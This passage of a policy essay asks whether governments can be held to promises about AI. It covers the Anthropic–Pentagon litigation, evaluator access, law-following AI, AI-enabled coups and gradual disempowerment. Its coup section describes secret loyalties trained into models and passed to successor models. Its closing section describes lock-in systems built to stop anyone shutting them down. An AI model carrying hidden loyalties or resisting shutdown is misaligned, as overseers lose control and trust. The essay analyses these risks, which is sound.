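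Anthropic's limited control over Claude did not protect it either. The company told the court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models that never change. Anthropic was therefore punished partly for its influence over Claude, even though it had too little influence to enforce its own pledge.

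OpenAI says it can update its filters itself, so it could start blocking a use without training a new model. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI anyway, probably because OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and officials expected its filters to allow whatever they considered lawful. This suggests the Pentagon objected less to a supplier being able to block uses than to the prospect of a supplier doing so.

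A later defense secretary could still use the majority's reading against OpenAI's filters. Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Technical controls can partly replace courts in enforcing a promise, because they can stop a breach directly. But a company that uses them against its own government still needs courts to protect it from retaliation.

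### Would a fixed refusal escape the problem?

At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer raised fears that Anthropic wanted "an operational veto" over lawful uses and that its software might contain limits the government didn't know about, according to Bloomberg Government. A company might answer both fears by publishing in advance a short list of uses its software will refuse, letting the Pentagon test those refusals, and giving up any power to add to the list later.

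Claude Gov already had some of these features, since an installed copy does not change and the Pentagon tests each new version without Anthropic's supervision. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission.

Judge Katsas was unconvinced because the military would soon need a newer model. Axios reported that he said AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". So besides keeping one model's refusals unchanged, the company would have to promise that later models would not refuse anything the current one accepts, and the Pentagon would have to be free to reject any that did.

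Testing would help enforce that promise, but it would miss rare refusals. If a new model wrongly refused one request in 10,000, a thousand random tests would have only about a 10% chance of finding one. Testers can do better by concentrating on the requests that matter most, such as those a commander might make under attack.

A fixed refusal would therefore answer much of the Pentagon's practical objection, but it would probably still fail under the majority's reading of the law, because the model would still be declining a task, even if it did so openly. Henderson thought Congress had never meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. If the full court adopted her view, publishing a refusal in advance would give a company real protection. Judge Lin's narrower reading of the other procurement law already supports that result, and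 the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that law's definition.

Locking a refusal into a model also makes mistakes harder to correct. If nobody had been able to change the refusals that affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency might have had to wait for the next model.

A fixed refusal, like the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example, makes it harder for the company to give in. A government gains little by threatening a company over a model the company cannot alter. But the protection lasts only until the company trains a replacement, perhaps a few months later, when the government can demand that the new model refuse nothing.

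### Can outside evaluators see what the military does?

Outside monitors could make a breach more likely to be discovered, which would raise p in the earlier rule for when a government keeps its promise. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that October that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

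METR has already used that freedom to criticise Anthropic. In November it published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered the most informative evidence, arguing that publishing it could help other developers speed up their work. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about much of the evidence.

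OpenAI announced similar agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These evaluators study the companies' models and research, but probably cannot see how the Pentagon uses either company's products. Anthropic itself could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so an evaluator with the same access as an employee could not either. At OpenAI, an evaluator would need a security clearance and the government's permission to look at classified work. There is no public sign that any of the four organisations has both.

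The comparison with bank examiners is also too generous. Examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot make them leave. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A government regulator would not solve this problem, because the monitor's job here is to find out whether the government itself is breaking a promise.

Some officials can already see classified work, but the president has power over many of them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, including the Pentagon's. That September a judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but she declined to reinstate them. Trump also dismissed three members of the board that reviews the effect of counterterrorism programmes on privacy, leaving it with too few members to act. Congressional committees are more independent,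 but their members usually cannot tell the public what they learn in secret.

### Could states check each other's promises?

Promises between states have never relied much on courts, so arms control treaties often use inspection instead. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI systems are harder to count because they can be copied and run on ordinary computers. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed checking the specialised chips that companies use to train large models. Each chip would occasionally store a trace of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare the traces with the developer's account of how it trained the model.

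Inspectors can look for a secret training run by checking a fairly small random sample of chips. If a country used 1% of its chips for the run and each of those chips kept a trace, checking 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But inspectors would also need to know where all the chips were, because a country could hide an unregistered data centre.

Shavit's method would suit checking a promise not to train models above a certain size. It would be much less useful for checking a promise about how a state uses a model, because the same model can plan food deliveries or pick out dissidents. Searching citizens' records also takes far less computing than training a large model, so it would be hard to detect.

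For autonomous weapons, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that states keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and decided. The state would keep the record secret but give an international body a short code calculated from it. If investigators later questioned an attack, the state could hand over the record, and they could use the code to check whether the record had been changed. This would protect military secrets while making it harder to invent a human decision afterwards. But a state could leave out some attacks or refuse to release a record, and the code cannot show that the operator thought seriously before approving an attack.

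States are also unlikely to check every kind of promise. China has good reason to check whether American weapons choose their own targets, but much less reason to check whether the US government is spying on Americans. Verification between states is therefore more likely to work for weapons than for domestic surveillance.

### Should AI refuse unlawful orders?

AI systems could also enforce some promises by refusing to break the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this idea. In one version, developers hold an AI system to the legal rules that would bind a person doing the same work, whether or not those rules apply to software. In another, legislators impose legal duties directly on AI systems. The paper treats obedience to law as a minimum that would supplement other safeguards and the regulation of AI companies.

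This has an advantage over Anthropic's limits, because legislatures would decide what the model refuses. It should also be easier to reconcile with an "any lawful use" term, since the model would refuse only what the government has no right to do. The Pentagon would still object if the model refused something its lawyers had approved, and a mistaken refusal could stop an important operation.

The harder problem is who decides what the law requires. Kolt and colleagues note that designers must choose which country's law a system follows, which areas of law count, how it interprets them and how certain its obedience must be. They list legislatures, courts, developers and users as groups that could decide which country's law applies. For example, a system that followed Hungary's facial recognition law would help police identify people at a banned Pride march, while one that followed EU law might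 refuse, so the Hungarian police would presumably buy the first.

A government could also control the legal information the system uses. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving systems regularly updated databases of legal rules to consult. A system that relied on Poland's official journal would have missed the Constitutional Tribunal rulings that the government refused to publish, so it would have kept applying laws those rulings had struck down.

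Law-following AI looks most useful where a court has already given a clear order. In the Minnesota case described earlier, a judge barred the government at 10:06 a.m. from moving a detainee out of the state, and officials moved him at 2:10 p.m. An AI system that checked court dockets before booking transfers could have refused to book this one, if the court had posted the order in time. The government has blamed many such violations on administrative errors and poor communication, which such a check would catch. Officials could switch the check off, but they could then no longer easily call a violation an accident.

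That check works only if a judge is willing to issue the order. Where judges are too frightened or too loyal to rule against the government, the system has no order to follow. It must then either interpret the law itself, which gives its developer much of the power that Anthropic's critics feared, or accept the government's interpretation, in which case it will refuse very little that officials want to do.

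AI may also shape the law it is supposed to follow. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce law, and warns that they could make legal doctrine more malleable. A government could then ask one model for a legal opinion that permits a search, and give that opinion to another model that carries out the search. If the first model concluded that the search was illegal, officials could reword the question and try again.

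## Does AI change a ruler's reasons to keep a promise?

Government lawyers sometimes refuse to give the opinion a president wants. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting US attorney general, would not certify that a secret surveillance programme was lawful. President George W. Bush renewed it anyway, but Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and other officials prepared to resign, and Bush backed down within days. He suspended the bulk collection of data about Americans' internet messages until a secret court approved it on a new legal basis that July.

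Comey and Mueller's only power over Bush was that they could resign, which mattered because he needed them and feared the scandal. Earlier rulers kept their promises to lenders, taxpayers and soldiers, who had similar power because they could withhold money or service the rulers needed. If AI can do these people's work, a ruler loses less when they refuse to do it.

The earlier rule for when a government keeps its promise shows how this might matter. Suppose again that the government gains 10 by breaking its promise, that the court's penalty is 10, and that people's cooperation is worth 4 to it in each period. The chance of detection is 80%, and the government is fairly patient (δ = 0.8). If AI can replace a share a of that cooperation, the promise holds when

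10 ≤ 0.8[10q + 16(1 − a)]

The promise fails once AI can replace about 41% of the cooperation if courts are weak (q = 0.3), or about 78% if they are strong (q = 0.9). Replacing people therefore seems to do the most damage where courts are already weak, although these numbers are invented. The calculation also assumes that the strength of the courts is fixed, which may understate the damage, because AI might also replace the officials who carry out court rulings.

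### Could a leader do without supporters?

Even dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that they would no longer need one if AI that obeyed them performed the state's key functions. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the idea in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. They note that anyone seizing power illegally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI could fight, plan and administer as well as these people do, a small group would need only to control the AI.

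The report describes three ways to get that control. A head of state could openly have military and government AI built to obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, and that model might pass the loyalty on to models it helps build. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons.

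There is good evidence that refusals matter. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to parliament. Various commanders refused orders, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says this probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Within three hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers got into the chamber and voted to end martial law.

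The rest of the case relies on argument rather than evidence, because no army has AI that could replace most of its soldiers and nobody has yet taken over a country this way. The weakest premise is that one person could gain reliable control of so much automated force before anyone stopped him. Generals, legislators and rival companies would all have reason to object while they still could. Developers also cannot guarantee that an AI system will obey orders, so a leader who replaced his guards with AI would be taking a large risk.

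Causing damage takes fewer people than governing does. A forum post from May 2026, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model reduces the number of people needed for targeted disruption. This is plausible for cyberattacks, but a group that shuts down a ministry's computers still has to get people to obey it.

Forethought suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command, and requiring several people to authorise its use. A leader would then need other people's consent even after he no longer needed their labour. But these rules would have to be harder to revoke than Directive 3000.09, which the defense secretary can rewrite alone.

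### What if nobody seizes power?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that citizens could lose their influence without a coup or any plan to bring one about. Their argument about states runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments serve citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI becomes able to do most of this work, and AI companies' profits replace wages as the main source of tax.
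3. Governments adopt AI because it is cheaper and more obedient, and because they fear falling behind other countries.
4. Ignoring citizens then costs a government less, and AI surveillance helps it stop protests before they grow.
5. Elections may continue, but they have less effect on what the government does.

The second step would be a large change, because workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century. Governments could tax AI companies and give the money to people who had lost their wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would also give the state economic power over its citizens.

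The fifth step is the hardest to accept. Rich democracies already pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, and politicians are usually afraid to cut them because pensioners vote. One could reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state does need. Kulveit and colleagues say that the importance of the state's dependence on workers is easy to miss because we have never seen a society without it. That is true, but it also means nobody has observed what they predict.

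Davidson replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He accepts that states would have less incentive to serve citizens whose labour they no longer needed. But he expects power to pass to a fairly small number of investors, executives and officials, and sees little reason why they would lose control too if AI systems did what they were told. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI does what it is told is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals. David Duvenaud, who wrote the original paper with Kulveit, is much more pessimistic. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, from any cause, at 70–80%, though neither his figure nor Davidson's comes from data.

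The disagreement matters less for promises to ordinary people, since most of them would lose their bargaining power in either case. Davidson points out that people will still own shares and other assets, but this helps only those who have them, and only while the state continues to protect property. People whose savings are seized today can usually recover by earning a wage, which they could not do if their labour had no value.

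Davidson also argues that slow changes leave time to respond. Hadshar is less confident that existing safeguards will adapt. She says in an interview that checks and balances evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds", and that a leader with a vast AI workforce might get round them. A court that takes six months to hear a case is much less useful against an agency that can redesign a programme overnight.

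Foreigners could lose their leverage too. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) argues that colonial powers depended on the labour of the poorer countries they exploited, whereas countries with advanced AI may not need poorer countries' workers, markets or political cooperation. This is again an argument, not a finding, and it probably understates the continuing value of minerals, land and votes in international bodies. If it is right, though, a promise such as the 2023 declaration on military AI would be less believable to countries that have little else to withhold.

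### What do oil states show?

The closest comparison is with *rentier states*, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources and need little tax from their citizens. In a 2001 study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil states were 50% more likely than other states to have autocratic rulers.

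Oil may not be the cause, since a badly governed country may depend on oil because other businesses won't invest there. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to separate the two explanations by comparing each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and that in some tests the countries became more democratic.

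Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in 2014. They agreed that oil might have had no harmful effect before the 1970s, but found a pronounced one from about 1980. They suggested that foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until governments took control of the industry in the 1970s. This is plausible, since oil money can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if he receives it. But they proposed the turning point after seeing the earlier results, so the pattern is weaker evidence for their explanation than a successful prediction would be.

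If they are right, it matters a great deal who gets the profits from AI. *Position* (2026) urges governments to tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax may well help people who lose their jobs, but it would also make the state's income more like oil revenue. A later government could keep the tax and cut the payments to citizens, so courts or voters would still have to protect the promise.

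The paper also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is badly wrong for Oman, where average income is above $20,000 a year, and for Saudi Arabia, where it is higher. Saudi citizens receive generous public services but cannot vote their rulers out. So rulers who don't need taxpayers may still share their wealth, while giving people little power to make them do so.

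Fear of unrest is one reason rulers share oil wealth. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. Oil had freed him from needing taxes, but he still needed soldiers and police who would obey him if crowds filled the streets. An AI security force could remove that need too, so AI could have a larger effect than oil. But private companies own most advanced AI, whereas the Saudi state owns its oil.

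Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin found that between 1960 and 2006, governments were more likely to seize oil companies when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. This is better evidence on whether oil makes rulers break promises than studies of democracy, which don't show it directly. Norway was already an established democracy with independent courts when companies found oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. Its experience suggests that a government can live partly on resource income and still keep its promises, though Norway also continued to tax its citizens heavily.

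### Would AI suppliers have a lender's leverage?

A ruler who replaces people with AI still depends on the companies that supply the models, chips and electricity. Those companies might be able to demand that he keep his promises, as Parliament and the Crown's lenders did. Their leverage depends partly on how soon he would feel the effects if they stopped supplying him.

| Who refuses | What the ruler loses | How soon |
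|---|---|---|
| Soldiers or police | The operation under way | At once |
| An AI company hosting its own model | The use of the model | At once |
| An AI company whose model the state has installed | Newer versions | Over months |
| Chip makers | Replacements and extra capacity | Over years |
| Power companies | The data centres they supply | At once, unless the state takes over the supply |

In theory, chip makers have the strongest bargaining position. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. An American or Chinese leader can't simply seize factories in another country. But chips already in a data centre keep working, so refusing to sell new ones would not quickly stop a coup or a crackdown. A power company can act faster, but the ruler can seize its plants and cables,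 so it is as exposed as the mine owners in the obsolescing bargain.

AI companies have little leverage if the government can easily replace them, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. A sole supplier's refusal would matter far more, but its managers could also misuse that power. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes this danger as one of secret loyalties.

Using several suppliers reduces that danger. Suppose a government has three models from separate companies check one another's work, and each has a 10% chance of containing a secret loyalty. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.1%. This protects the government from a disloyal company, but it doesn't protect citizens from a government whose president can order all three companies to make their models obey him.

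AI companies with plenty of leverage over a government may use it only for themselves. Like the privileged lenders Stasavage studied, they could secure payment, electricity and favourable regulation, and let the government decide how it uses AI for surveillance. Their staff may care more about whether the government keeps its promises on the use of AI. Forethought proposes that researchers at different companies individually pledge not to work on certain uses, arguing that their high salaries show how much their employers need them. That bargaining power may not last, since many of these researchers are trying to build AI that can do their own jobs.

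### Who can watch whom?

AI could make some broken promises easier to discover. An official can give an illegal instruction aloud and leave no record, but an AI system can keep a log of every instruction it receives and every file it opens. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they "think out loud" and other AI systems can search their records for suspicious behaviour. But a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it, so logs of its actions are probably better evidence.

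In the earlier example with weak courts, raising the chance of detection from 80% to 100% would give the ruler reason to keep the promise until AI could replace 56% of people's cooperation, instead of 41%. That requires someone independent to see the logs, but Forethought notes that government contracts often require companies to keep none of the data. It proposes treating the logs as official records, sending automatic warnings to congressional committees or a special court, and letting whistleblowers in national security agencies talk to Congress. No government has yet shown that such a system works for classified AI, so citizens can't yet rely on better detection.

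The same technology helps a government watch its citizens. The marchers in Budapest were safer because of their numbers, but AI surveillance could identify the organisers before a crowd formed. Kolt expects AI's ability to gather information and enforce rules to both strengthen and undermine institutions based on the rule of law. Which effect is larger will depend on who has access to the records, and governments currently have much better access to citizens' data than citizens have to the government's.

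### Could AI make a promise last?

AI might also give rulers a new way to bind themselves. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that people who disagree could jointly design AI systems to carry out a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. They link this to the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 argument that a declining country may start a war because it can't trust a rising rival to keep a peace deal once the rival is stronger. The declining country would have less reason to attack if the deal were enforced by an AI system that neither country could control.

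The AI would first need a lasting record of what the parties had agreed. Computers can copy digital information exactly and correct errors by comparing copies. For example, if each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error in the same place, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03%. The parties could also store an AI "judge" that had learned what they meant, including how the agreement should apply in unusual cases. The system could start a fresh copy of this judge for each new dispute, so that nothing learned in earlier disputes would have changed its values.

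Other copies would test and supervise the AI systems that carried out the agreement, and reset any that began to behave differently. Finally, the AI would need enough power to stop anyone from shutting it down. The authors argue that an institution built this way could last for millions of years if it had uncontested military and economic dominance. They claim this would be feasible, not that it is likely, and nobody has built anything close to it.

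They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and that developers have learned to give it the intended goals. For a promise between rivals, each side would also need to check that the other had not built a secret loyalty into the system. Copying the system cannot fix this, because every copy would have the same flaw. A shorter commitment might need less. For instance, two countries could have AI systems monitor a weapons agreement for ten years, though each would still have to trust the other not to interfere with the systems.

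If a ruler can retrain or switch off an AI meant to enforce his promises, it binds him no more than a law he can repeal. If he can't, he must have given up real power, and a ruler whom nobody can constrain has little reason to do that for people he doesn't need. He has a much better reason to build a lasting system that protects himself.

A system that reliably fulfills a ruler's promises could still be terrible. He might promise his family permanent control of the army, or promise to punish anyone who joins a banned party, and AI could carry out either promise after he died. Without AI, his successors might change their minds or his officers might refuse, so citizens could at least hope that the promise would not outlast him.

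History gives some idea of what they would lose. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that changes of leader were by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if people did not age. Most dictators therefore seem to lose power for reasons other than ageing, such as coups and revolts. If so, an AI force that removed the need for human supporters would do more to keep a dictator in power than a longer life would.

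Finnveden and colleagues think some lasting institutions could be good, such as one that protects basic rights and can be changed only by democratic vote. Citizens would need to secure such an institution while the government still needed them, because a ruler who could already ignore elections would have no reason to agree to it.
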